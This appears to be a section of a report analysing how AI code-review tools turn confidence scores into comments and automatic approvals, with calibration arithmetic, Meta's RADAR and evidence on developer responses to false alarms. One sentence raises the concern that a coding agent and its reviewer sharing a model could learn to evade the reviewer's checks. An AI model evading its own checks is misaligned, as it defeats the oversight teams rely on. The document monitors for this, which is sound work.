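Security teams already use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known vulnerability within the next 30 days. It doesn't estimate the probability that code contains an undiscovered one. FIRST, an association of security-incident response teams, publishes updated scores daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes the inputs, which include the product's vendor, the vulnerability's age, online mentions and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

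These probabilities are fairly easy to test, because there are many known vulnerabilities and each prediction covers a short period. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared the scores for December 1, 2022, with the attacks observed through December 30. Version 3 of EPSS had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.45 for version 2 and 0.36 for version 1. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, reports a further 23% improvement for version 5, released in June 2026.

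The developers have also checked calibration. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compares the original model's predictions with observed frequencies in a reliability diagram and describes the model as "fairly well-calibrated". However, 76% of its predictions were 2% or less, which left much less data for testing the high scores. Scores tended to be higher for vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit, with a median of 5.7% compared with 0.8% overall. Outsiders cannot fully repeat such tests, because FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model. The tests also treat a vulnerability as unexploited if nobody detects the attacks on it.

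EPSS cannot score a clean review because it scores only vulnerabilities that someone has already found and registered. The risk from undiscovered flaws depends on whether any exist, whether an attacker finds one, and whether the attacker then uses it. At best, EPSS is a rough guide to the last of these. It also doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or what protections a particular company has.

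Code can have many flaws even when the chance of exploitation is low. SecurityWeek notes that there are no public reports of anyone successfully exploiting a curl vulnerability in a real attack, yet dozens of vulnerabilities are known in a curl release from April 2026.

### Limits on demonstrating very high reliability

Two 1993 papers on safety-critical software explain why a team can prove little by relying on its record, such as a year in which no change the reviewer approved led to a security incident.

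Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time *t* without failing. If the observer had no strong opinion about its failure rate beforehand, and conditions stay the same, the chance that it runs for a further time *s* without failing is

P(no failure during s) = t / (t + s)

After one year without a failure, the chance of another such year is therefore only 50%. Reaching 99% would take 99 years without a failure. For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A test of a billion hours would last about 114,000 years on one machine, and even then the chance of another billion hours without a failure would be 50%. Anyone who claims such reliability after a practical amount of testing must be relying mostly on what they believed before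 the test.

The assumption that conditions will stay the same is especially doubtful in security. A year without incidents, when few attackers had access to a model that writes exploits well, is poor evidence about a year when many attackers have access to one.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion about testing. They also found that combining several independently written programs does not avoid the problem, because showing that the programs' failures are independent takes as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. The same problem arises with AI reviewers. Two reviewers that each miss 1% of vulnerabilities would together miss only 0.01% if their misses were independent. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a team would need to test both reviewers on about 30,000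 representative known vulnerabilities and find none that both missed.

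## How deployed tools turn scores into comments and approvals

For each suspected bug, an AI code reviewer either posts a comment or drops the suspicion. At some companies, it also either approves a change or sends it to a person. Most tools make these decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. OpenAI, Uber, Anthropic, Atlassian and Meta have described how their tools do this, but their descriptions don't include how often each score turns out to be right.

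### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of each comment from OpenAI's reviewer to outweigh its expected cost. A comment about a real bug saves time later. Checking the comment takes time whether or not the bug is real, and a false alarm does further damage, for example by prompting a needless edit. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is real, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the extra cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit is

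p·S − V − (1 − p)·F

The comment is worth posting if this is above zero, which means that

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a real finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The threshold for posting a finding is then 15/70, or about 21%. Posting a finding with a 50% chance of being real saves the team 20 minutes on average, while posting one with a 10% chance wastes 8 minutes.

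The threshold depends heavily on how much time the problem would take up if it were missed. If a security flaw would take 40 hours to deal with after release, the same costs give a threshold of 0.6%. If a typo would waste only 2 minutes, the formula gives 125%, so the comment isn't worth posting even when it is certainly right. This happens whenever checking a comment takes longer than the problem would. Trębacz and colleagues also point out that a correct comment about style can do more harm than good. They give no values for the three costs. These may change over time, since developers who see many false alarms may start to skip comments.

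The rule only works if *p* is calibrated. Suppose a reviewer gives 100 findings a 30% probability each, but only 10 are real. The team posts them all, expecting to gain 600 minutes, but loses 800. An underconfident reviewer causes the opposite mistake. If findings with a stated probability of 15% are real 40% of the time, the team drops them and misses an average gain of 13 minutes on each.

A team can sometimes make up for poor calibration by moving the threshold instead of correcting the scores. But if a raw score of 70% means a 21% chance for one kind of bug and a 5% chance for another, no single threshold suits both.

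Developers can also make OpenAI's reviewer stricter or more lenient without a numerical threshold, by giving it written instructions. These range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. When automated checks grade a model's code during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms because nobody has to read them.

### How tools set the threshold

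*uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes Uber's system, in which three assistants look for bugs, breaches of Uber's coding conventions, and security flaws. A second prompt has a model grade each comment and give it a confidence score. Uber filters comments by this score, with a separate threshold for each assistant, programming language and category of comment. Other filters merge near-duplicates and remove categories that developers have rarely found valuable. In Uber's 2025 tests, the system did best when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the comments and OpenAI's o4-mini-high graded them.

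Uber adjusts these thresholds using developer feedback and a set of changes with known problems, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. A threshold of 0.9 for one category and 0.6 for another could be equally strict. But developers can only rate the comments they see, so their ratings can show that a threshold is too low, but not that it is too high, unless the team also samples suppressed comments.

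In Anthropic's code-review plugin, five agents examine the change in different ways, such as looking for bugs or reading the history of the files. Each finding gets a score from 0 to 100, and by default the plugin posts those that score at least 80. Users can change this threshold by editing the plugin's instructions.

If the score were a probability, 80% would be a strict threshold. With the checking and false-alarm times from the example, it would be the right choice only if a real finding saved about 9 minutes. If a real finding saved 60 minutes, a false alarm would have to waste more than three and a half hours to justify an 80% threshold.

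The score combines how likely an issue is to be real with how important it is. In Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill code-review*, a third-party copy of the plugin's instructions, a score of 50 means a verified but minor issue, and 75 means a real and important one. A finding can therefore be almost certainly true and still score 50. Anthropic tells users that issues scoring 80 or more are "usually correct", but doesn't say how often.

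Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, trained a classifier to choose which AI comments to post. It started with ModernBERT, a small language model, and trained it further on more than 53,000 comments by its AI reviewer, each labeled with whether the author of the change later edited the line the comment was attached to. The classifier scores new comments from 0 to 1. Atlassian chose the minimum score for posting a comment with A/B tests, which compare results for users who get different versions.

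The classifier learns from recorded outcomes, so its score is closer to a probability than a grade produced by prompting a model. But the score estimates the chance of an edit, not of a bug. The classifier's only input is the text of the comment, so a comment that is correct about one program gets the same score when it is wrong about another.

The first version of Atlassian's classifier was trained on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of repositories. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its own repositories, the share of comments followed by an edit fell from about 40% to 33%. Retraining on the larger set brought it back to about 40%. The share stayed steady when Atlassian switched the model that writes the comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5. That result is reassuring about the average, but some scores could have become too high and others too low without changing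 it.

### What the developer sees

Most of these tools use their scores internally and don't show them to developers. OpenAI's hosted reviewer, for example, posts only problems with the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. By contrast, the script in the guide for companies that run the reviewer themselves attaches the confidence score to each comment.

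| Tool | Score described by the company | What developers see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's uReview | Confidence score for each comment | Comments that pass the filters |
| Anthropic's plugin | 0 to 100 | Comments that score at least 80 |
| Anthropic's managed Code Review | None | Severity label and explanation |
| Atlassian's reviewer | 0 to 1 | Comments above the threshold |
| OpenAI's hosted reviewer | None | P0 and P1 problems |
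| OpenAI's self-hosted version | 0 to 1 | Comments with the score and usually a priority |

The script in OpenAI's guide posts every finding the model returns, whatever its score, so developers have to decide whether a comment marked "Confidence: 0.35" is worth checking.

Anthropic's managed Code Review is a separate product from the plugin. Each finding has an expandable section that explains why the reviewer flagged it and how it verified the problem. The review's status on the pull request is always "neutral", so it never blocks a merge by itself. A team that wants to block merges can do so with its own script, which reads the number of findings at each severity. Reviews that fail or time out also have a neutral status, and only the title distinguishes them from completed ones. A script that checks only the status could treat a failed review as a clean one.

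Teams can also change what the managed product reports. In an instructions file, they can redefine "Important", limit the number of minor comments, or restrict findings in some folders to those that are "near-certain and severe". Similarly, Anthropic's local review command reports only its highest-confidence findings at the lowest effort level and covers more at higher levels. Two clean reviews can therefore reflect different thresholds, so a team that measures how often clean reviews miss bugs should record the settings.

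### What the published success rates count

Companies often publish the share of comments that developers liked or acted on. They define this share differently, so the tool with the highest percentage isn't necessarily the most accurate.

| Tool | Published figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Under 1% | Findings that engineers marked incorrect |
| Uber's uReview | 75% | Comments that engineers using the tool marked useful |
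| Uber's uReview | 65% | Comments that did not reappear when the tool reviewed the final code |
| OpenAI's reviewer | 52.7% | Comments that authors addressed with a code change |
| Atlassian's reviewer | 40–45% | Comments whose line the author later edited |

Anthropic's figure may depend as much on how often engineers rate findings as on how often the findings are wrong. If engineers rated only 5% of the findings and marked 15% of those incorrect, the published figure would be 0.75%. The launch post does not give the share that engineers rated. Anthropic also reports that 54% of its changes now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. Of changes with more than 1,000 lines, 84% get findings, with an average of 7.5. These numbers don't measure whether the comments are correct.

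Uber's 75% depends on which engineers choose to rate comments, and a comment can be useful without describing a bug. Uber measures the 65% automatically, by running the reviewer five times on the final version of the change and counting a comment as addressed if no run produces a similar one. Uber found that five runs virtually eliminate missed detections. But if the tool reproduces a comment in only 20% of runs, the comment will be absent from all five about a third of the time, even if nobody has changed the code. Comments that rarely reappear may also be the most likely to be wrong.

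Roy Choudhary and colleagues compare the 65% with 51% for human comments. The human figure is stricter because it counts only comments that the code's author both agreed identified a bug and addressed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that uReview is more accurate than human reviewers.

Google measured how much a similar method overcounts resolved comments. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, a tool that checks code against Google's coding practices. Across 6,000 cases, half of the tool's comments no longer appeared on the same lines of the final code. The code's author had directly resolved the problem for only 80% of those comments, so the estimated resolution rate was about 40% rather than 50%.

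Atlassian's measure has the same weakness, because an author may edit a line for reasons unrelated to the comment. It can also undercount, since an author can fix a problem by editing a different line. Its figure for human comments is about 45%, close to the AI reviewer's 40–45%.

To check whether its threshold is right, a team needs results for each range of scores, because even a perfectly measured average can be above the threshold while some comments fall below it. Suppose a tool posts 100 comments, of which 60 each have an 80% chance of being real and 40 each have a 12% chance. About 53% are real overall, far above the 21% threshold. But using the time estimates from the earlier example, each of the 40 weaker comments loses the team 6.6 minutes on average, so the team would do better to drop them.

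### Results on human and AI code

Trębacz and colleagues also report that OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Those comments led to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes.

The reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's changes, or the people responsible for those changes may respond differently. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. They track this comparison because Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, which could learn to evade its own checks.

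Their test on known bugs gives a less favorable result for AI-written code. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed, then measured what share GPT-5.1-Codex could find under different limits on its reasoning. It consistently found a larger share in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster as they tightened the limit.

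Recall in this test is measured against what the earlier reviewer found, so the true recall is probably lower. A clean review may also be weaker evidence when the code is AI-written, especially when the reviewer has a small budget. Trębacz and colleagues report that a larger budget mostly improves calibration and reduces false alarms, but their graphs show recall and don't compare stated probabilities with outcomes.

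OpenAI has also seen positive reactions to more than 80% of the reviewer's comments that received a reaction, and fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes. These results are encouraging, but they don't test calibration.

### When a change can skip human review

Approving a change without a person is a different decision from posting a comment, so it needs its own threshold. Let *R* be the cost of a human review, *L* the loss if the change causes an incident, and *d* the chance that a human reviewer would prevent it. If incidents are the only concern, human review is worth its cost when

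p > R / (d·L)

where *p* is now the probability that the change causes an incident. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes, an incident costs 1,000 hours of work, and a human reviewer would prevent a quarter of incidents. The threshold is then 0.1%. A system has to distinguish very small probabilities to apply such a rule.

Meta built its Diff Risk Score to rank changes by this kind of risk. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali and colleagues developed versions that predict severe faults affecting users. Experts at Meta investigate each incident and identify its cause, so the labels are probably more accurate than those from SZZ.

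The researchers tested the models on about 181,000 changes from one part of the company, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused an incident. They compared language models that read the change itself with a logistic regression that used facts about the change, its files and its author. The table shows how many incidents came from the changes each model ranked riskiest.

| Model | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
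| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, trained to predict incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The language model ranks changes by risk much better than chance, but even the changes it ranks as riskiest rarely cause incidents. The riskiest 10%, roughly 18,100 changes, contained about 129 of the 305 incidents, a rate of 0.7%.

Abreu and colleagues trained the model to answer 0 or 1 and used the probabilities of those two tokens to get a risk score. They did this instead of asking the model for a number because they expected its answers to be uncalibrated. But they also resampled the training data, reducing the number of safe changes for each one that caused an incident from about 430 to five. This multiplied the odds of an incident in the training data by about 86. A change with a true risk of 1% would get a score of about 46% by the formula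 for rebalanced data.

The researchers judged the models by the share of incidents they caught, which depends only on the ranking, so this distortion would not show up in their results. The inflation matters if someone reads the score as a probability. At Meta, developers see their change's score, the reasons for it, and ways to reduce the risk, such as writing a better test plan. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* describes a newer version, built on Llama 3 70B, that also takes its score from the tokens 0 and 1. The paper does not state whether the training data were resampled in the same way.

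That study also tested highlighting the parts of a change that the model gave the most weight, to show where the risk lies. In 54% of cases, the top two blocks of changed code included lines that had caused an outage, and developers had to read only 26% of the changed lines on average.

Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods when developers could not merge changes for fear of disrupting an important event. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, the company merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, "with minimal production impact". At the average rate in the 2024 study, about 17 incidents would be expected from that many changes, or about 4 if all the changes came from the half that iDiffLlama ranked safest, where the rate was about 0.04%.

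### How RADAR approves a change

Meta now uses the Diff Risk Score to help decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR, which Meta built because AI was producing more code than people could review. Over a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and significant lines per human-merged change more than doubled.

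RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from programs that apply a fixed rule, for example to update every use of a renamed function. People approve the rule once, and its changes can then merge without further AI review. Other automated changes come from AI tools that follow a prepared set of instructions, which Meta calls a runbook. To qualify, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people in the past 60 days. Each runbook can merge only a limited number of changes per day.

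Changes from AI tools then go through three checks, and must pass all of them:

1. Fixed rules exclude some kinds of code, such as open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law.
2. The Diff Risk Score must be low enough compared with those of other changes.
3. A language model reads the change and must find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security flaw or another listed risk disqualifies the change.

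Approved changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

Human-written changes go through similar checks, but the author must also meet requirements such as having relevant experience. A change that passes can merge immediately, and a human reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review.

RADAR uses the Diff Risk Score as a percentile. A threshold of P50 lets through the 50% of changes with the lowest scores, and P5 lets through only the lowest 5%. The threshold is P50 for runbooks with a strong safety record, P20 for other AI tools, and P5 for human authors by default. Each Meta organization can choose its own settings, and one effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the language model.

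A percentile controls how many changes skip human review but doesn't measure how risky they are. If every change at Meta became twice as likely to cause an incident, the same changes would still rank in the safest half. To apply a 0.1% threshold for incident risk, a team would need the observed incident rate at each percentile. It would also have to check changes near the cutoff, because the safest half can average well below 0.1% while changes near P50 are above it.

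The confidence of 8 out of 10 can't be used as a probability of an incident either. If it meant an 80% chance that the change was harmless, the change would be far riskier than average, because about 99.8% of all changes at Meta cause no outage. The number may describe the model's confidence that it classified the edits correctly. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes with scores of 8, 9 or 10 went wrong.

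### How much of RADAR's low incident rate is selection

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, with a peak of 25,000 reviews in a day. Reviewed changes had one third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the rate of production incidents. Adams and colleagues report that both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But RADAR's review may not have caused them, because RADAR selects changes that are already unlikely to cause problems.

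The 2024 study gives an idea of how large this effect could be. The half of the changes that iDiffLlama ranked safest contained 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's. Meta had put all these changes through its ordinary review, so the difference came from the changes themselves. RADAR adds further filters that favor simple edits, exclude sensitive code and block runbooks that have recently caused incidents. Together, these filters might account for most of the fiftyfold difference, even if the language model found no bugs.

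The ratio may also depend on the denominator. The published rates are calculated over all the changes RADAR reviewed, but it merged only 62% of them. If the incident count includes only those merged changes, their incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, rather than one fiftieth.

Meta also tested loosening the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% passed its verification stage. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased approvals without making the system less safe. However, they don't give the earlier approval rate, and they report reverts and incidents only for the whole set of 535,290 changes. A higher incident rate among changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles could therefore go unnoticed, because many of the changes in the set fall below the 25th.

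The paper discloses many of these limits. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and it altered the eligibility rules and the models during the rollout. Reverts and incidents are also imperfect signs of a defect, and when several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

The time savings are also hard to interpret. The median time in review was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for human-reviewed ones. The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submission to closing, but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

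Experts examined all the production incidents from RADAR's changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the paper's footnote on this is somewhat unclear. This suggests that skipping human review did little harm, but the experts were judging hypothetical reviews.

A more direct test would randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers and let RADAR handle the rest, but it would need more than 100,000 changes in each group. If other changes cause about 2 incidents per 1,000, and changes handled by RADAR cause incidents at one fiftieth of that rate, 100,000 RADAR changes would cause about four incidents. Even if human review prevented half of them, the difference between four and two would be too small to distinguish from chance.

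## How developers respond to false alarms and stated confidence

A comment from an AI reviewer prevents a bug only if a developer reads it, believes it and makes the right change. Much of the evidence on how developers respond to automated findings comes from static analyzers, which companies have used at scale for more than 20 years. Newer experiments test what happens when a coding tool also shows how uncertain it is.

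### How many false alarms developers tolerate

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company. Most also ran a static analysis tool during the interview and explained what they were doing. All 20 thought such tools were worth using, but 19 said the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to adjust, and 15 that the tools interrupted their work. Fourteen complained about the output, a category that includes false alarms and the number of warnings. One described a long list of warnings without context as "a bunch of junk to sift through".

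These counts show how many people raised each problem but don't measure how much it discouraged them. Still, more people complained that the warnings were hard to understand than complained about the output, so developers might not use a more accurate tool if its explanations were poor.

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) describes the experience of Coverity, a company that then had about 700 customers for its static analyzer. Coverity found that a false-alarm rate above 30% easily leads developers to ignore the tool and dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. The first few reports matter most, because a developer who sees three false alarms in a row may give up on the tool.

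Companies set different limits on false alarms, partly because they count them differently. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues define an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer takes no positive action. A warning about a real bug therefore counts as a false alarm if the developer doesn't understand the bug and leaves it alone, while a mistaken warning doesn't count if it prompts the developer to make the code more readable.

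| Setting | Limit on false alarms | What counts as a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverity's established checks | Under 20% | A report of something that is not a real error |
| Google's code review | Under 10% | A warning that leads to no positive action |
| Google's compiler, which blocks the code | None | A warning that leads to no positive action |

None of these limits comes from an experiment that varied the false-alarm rate. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% limit was at first somewhat arbitrary, although it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

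Coverity also found that developers often label a report false because they don't understand it. One programmer insisted that the C language allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Another dismissed a warning about a loop that could never run, because "a loop executes at least once". Coverity dropped some checks because their reports were too hard to explain, and for years it had no checks for concurrency errors.

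Such mistakes distort measured calibration in the same way as undiscovered bugs. If developers mark a quarter of the real findings false, a reviewer whose 80% scores are accurate looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. The error would be largest for complicated bugs, where developers most need help.

Developers also expect consistent results. Coverity tried to keep changes in its reported errors below 5% per release, and it avoided randomized methods. One customer had fixed about half of the 2,400 errors that an older version reported, then upgraded and saw 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the earlier version had missed so many. AI reviewers can give different answers to the same prompt, so developers may see inconsistent results even without an upgrade.

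### Accuracy, timing and effort

Facebook's experience shows that developers may not act on accurate warnings if they arrive at the wrong time. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that Infer, the company's analyzer for mobile apps and other software, at first checked the whole Android codebase every night. Infer's team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, but developers fixed almost none of the issues. When Infer ran the same analysis, with the same false-alarm rate, but commented on changes during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the issues.

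Developers explained that a nightly report forced them to stop thinking about their current task and work out an unrelated problem, whereas during a review they already had the code in mind. They added that the nightly issues were often irrelevant to their work, and that the person who had caused one might have left the company.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the kind of code being checked changed along with the timing. During review, Infer normally reports only issues that the change introduces. The nightly run covered old code, where testing and daily use had already exposed many of the bugs that mattered. Google saw a similar pattern in a survey, where developers considered 74% of the issues flagged by the compiler to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code that had already merged. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this gap to testing and review catching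 many errors before code merges.

Google's three attempts to introduce FindBugs suggest that good timing isn't enough either:

- In 2006, a team put the warnings from a nightly run on a dashboard, which few developers visited.
- In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.
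- Later, FindBugs posted its warnings during code review. Google dropped this in 2011, partly because effective false positives had cost the tool developers' trust. Individual settings also meant that people saw different results for the same code.

The third attempt used the timing that worked for Facebook, but too many of its warnings led to no action. The two companies' experiences suggest that a reviewer needs both accurate findings and a convenient time to report them.

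Developers' responses also depend on how much effort a fix takes. When Google sent developers ready-made corrections for code that had already merged, 57% of those surveyed were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. In the interviews by Johnson and colleagues, missing or poor automatic fixes were the most common difficulty, but some developers distrusted automatic changes and wanted to preview each fix before applying it.

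Facebook's experience shows that the probability that a developer will fix a reported bug can be very different from the probability that the bug is real. The chance of a fix rose from near zero to over 70% while the chance that a warning was real stayed about the same. A classifier trained on developers' reactions, like Atlassian's, could therefore become badly calibrated if the team merely changed when its comments appear.

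### Google's trial of bug prediction

In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (2013), Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed a bug prediction algorithm across Google to warn developers about risky files. They found no identifiable change in the developers' behavior.

According to Peters's (2013) review of their paper, Lewis and colleagues showed volunteers the results of existing methods, including one that ranks files by how many bugs developers have already fixed in them. From these conversations, they concluded that a prediction should give developers something to do, have an obvious reason behind it, and favor files that are causing problems now. They then built a version of the ranking that met the last two requirements. Lewis and colleagues attributed the lack of any effect to the predictions not giving developers something to do.

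*Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes an explanation from the person who wrote Google's original post about the system. Some developers already knew that a file was prone to bugs, but this didn't help them improve the code. Even after they fixed a problem, the file stayed flagged because it had been buggy recently. The flags also risked distracting developers from more useful warnings, such as those from FindBugs. Some teams did find the reports helpful for deciding which code to restructure.

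The trial compared behavior before and after the launch, so it could have missed a small effect. It also tested flags on files, not probabilities for changes. But the same difficulty could affect an AI reviewer that gives only a 30% chance that a change is defective. Even if the number is perfectly calibrated, the author doesn't know which line to look at. Meta's Diff Risk Score also gives reasons and suggestions for reducing the risk.

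A team can still use such a number without showing it to the author. Boyter quotes a suggestion to use bug predictions to decide which tests to run first, and RADAR uses risk scores to decide which changes need a human reviewer.

### Highlighting the code that may need changing

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of showing programmers where AI-written code might be wrong. Thirty employees of a large technology company each did three short Python tasks, with up to 10 minutes per task to correct a flawed solution by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had found least probable, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

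To predict the edits, the researchers first had six other programmers correct each solution, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of them changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

| Result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Predicted edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
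| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster when predicted edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Many participants ran out of time, which makes both measures harder to interpret.

The improbable tokens were often unrelated to errors. In one task, they included correct words such as "if" and "return", while the only token predicted to need editing was a stray zero that the programmer had to delete.

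Programmers changed more of the tokens they were predicted to edit when those tokens were highlighted, leaving 35% unchanged, compared with 54% without highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference, with 74% left unchanged, compared with 77% without highlights.

Such highlights probably can't do much better than this, because the predictions came from people who had solved the same three tasks. A tool that predicts edits in unfamiliar code will be wrong more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of how programmers edit AI suggestions.

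The task with the stray zero also showed a possible sign of overreliance. Deleting the zero was enough to pass the tests provided, but the program still failed in one special case. About as many people missed this case with the predicted edits (3 of 9) as with improbable tokens (3 of 10) or no highlights (2 of 11). But those who missed it submitted their code sooner with the predicted edits, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for improbable tokens and 7.5 for no highlights. People may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlighted code, but the groups are too small to be sure.

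In interviews afterwards, participants generally disliked the idea of one score for the whole program. One saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and others said they would still have to search for the error. Participants preferred shading on particular tokens to exact probabilities, and wanted to know why the tool was uncertain.

### Calibrated confidence inside a code editor

A tool can correct its confidence before showing it to developers. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether corrected confidence predicts which code suggestions developers accept. The study used about 24.8 million suggestions in Java, Python and Kotlin, collected over six months from about 760,000 devices. Developers accepted 26% of them. The suggestions came from a JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters, and the raw confidence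 in each suggestion was the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities.

| Confidence | ECE | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 0.30 | −0.56 |
| After one Platt correction for everyone | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| After a correction updated for each developer | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error, but the corrected confidence was slightly worse than always stating the 26% acceptance rate. This may be partly because the researchers had fitted the correction on about 20,000 separate examples to predict how closely the model's code matched hidden lines from a real file, rather than whether developers would accept it. But even corrections fitted to individual developers' own decisions had an average skill score of only 0.02. Confidence based on token probabilities seems to contain little information about what people will accept.

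Because developers sometimes accept faulty suggestions and reject correct ones, these results don't show how well the confidence predicts whether code is correct.

The study also examined how to display confidence. Three designers proposed signals, and five developers discussed them in interviews. The developers preferred explanations to numbers and wanted to set their own thresholds. Then 153 professional developers rated two mockups in a survey. One attached a yellow signal to a suggestion, and the other highlighted less reliable lines in a block of generated code. Of those who compared them, 51% preferred the highlighted lines, 37% preferred the signal, and 11% rejected both. The typical usefulness rating was 3 out of 5.

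Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers clearly prefer colors to numbers, but their survey didn't compare the two because both mockups used color. The evidence for the preference comes mainly from a small number of interviews, and nobody measured whether either display led to better decisions. A color also stands for a range of probabilities, so it is as misleading as a number if the confidence behind it is wrong.

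JetBrains has since proposed showing risk and confidence for separate parts of AI-written changes, so that reviewers can spend more effort on the riskier parts. Language models currently present all their code with the same apparent confidence. According to *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), JetBrains researchers developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed another 43. They based the proposal on what practitioners asked for and did not test whether it would help them catch more bugs.

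### Convincing false alarms

Developers can also trust AI too much. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, which found that programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, and more confident in it, than those without one. That study was about writing code, but developers could also be overconfident in an AI's review.

False alarms could lead developers to add bugs, though discussions of them usually assume that developers only lose some time. iabervon, a reader of the Linux news site LWN, raised this possibility in April 2026 in a discussion of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for changes to the Linux kernel. The comment, *False positive identification rate*, pointed out that a reviewer could catch half of the bugs in the code and still make it worse if its other comments led developers to add twice as many. Another user replied that this worry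 seemed overblown because, in their experience, Sashiko had never been wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and its less reliable comments were worded as doubts. Neither commenter had measured how often Sashiko's comments led developers to add bugs.

A short calculation shows when such a reviewer would do more harm than good. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is right, *a* the chance that a developer fixes the bug when it is, and *h* the chance that a false alarm leads to an edit that adds a bug. If all these bugs are equally serious, the comments reduce the number of bugs only if

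p·a > (1 − p)·h

which means that

p > h / (a + h)

Suppose developers fix 90% of the real bugs a reviewer flags. If 10% of false alarms lead to a new bug, the comments reduce the number of bugs as long as more than 10% of them are right. If the false alarms are so convincing that 45% lead to a new bug, more than a third of the comments must be right to reduce the number of bugs. A reviewer with higher precision could therefore do more damage than one with lower precision if its false alarms were more convincing.

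Earlier results show that such harmful edits occur. GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs when it reviewed and corrected Claude's solutions, and one suggested patch for curl would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Neither example gives a value of *h* for human developers, because the model made the edits itself in the first and the maintainers spotted the mistake in the second. A team could estimate *h* by checking the edits that followed a sample of false alarms.

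### What a review should report

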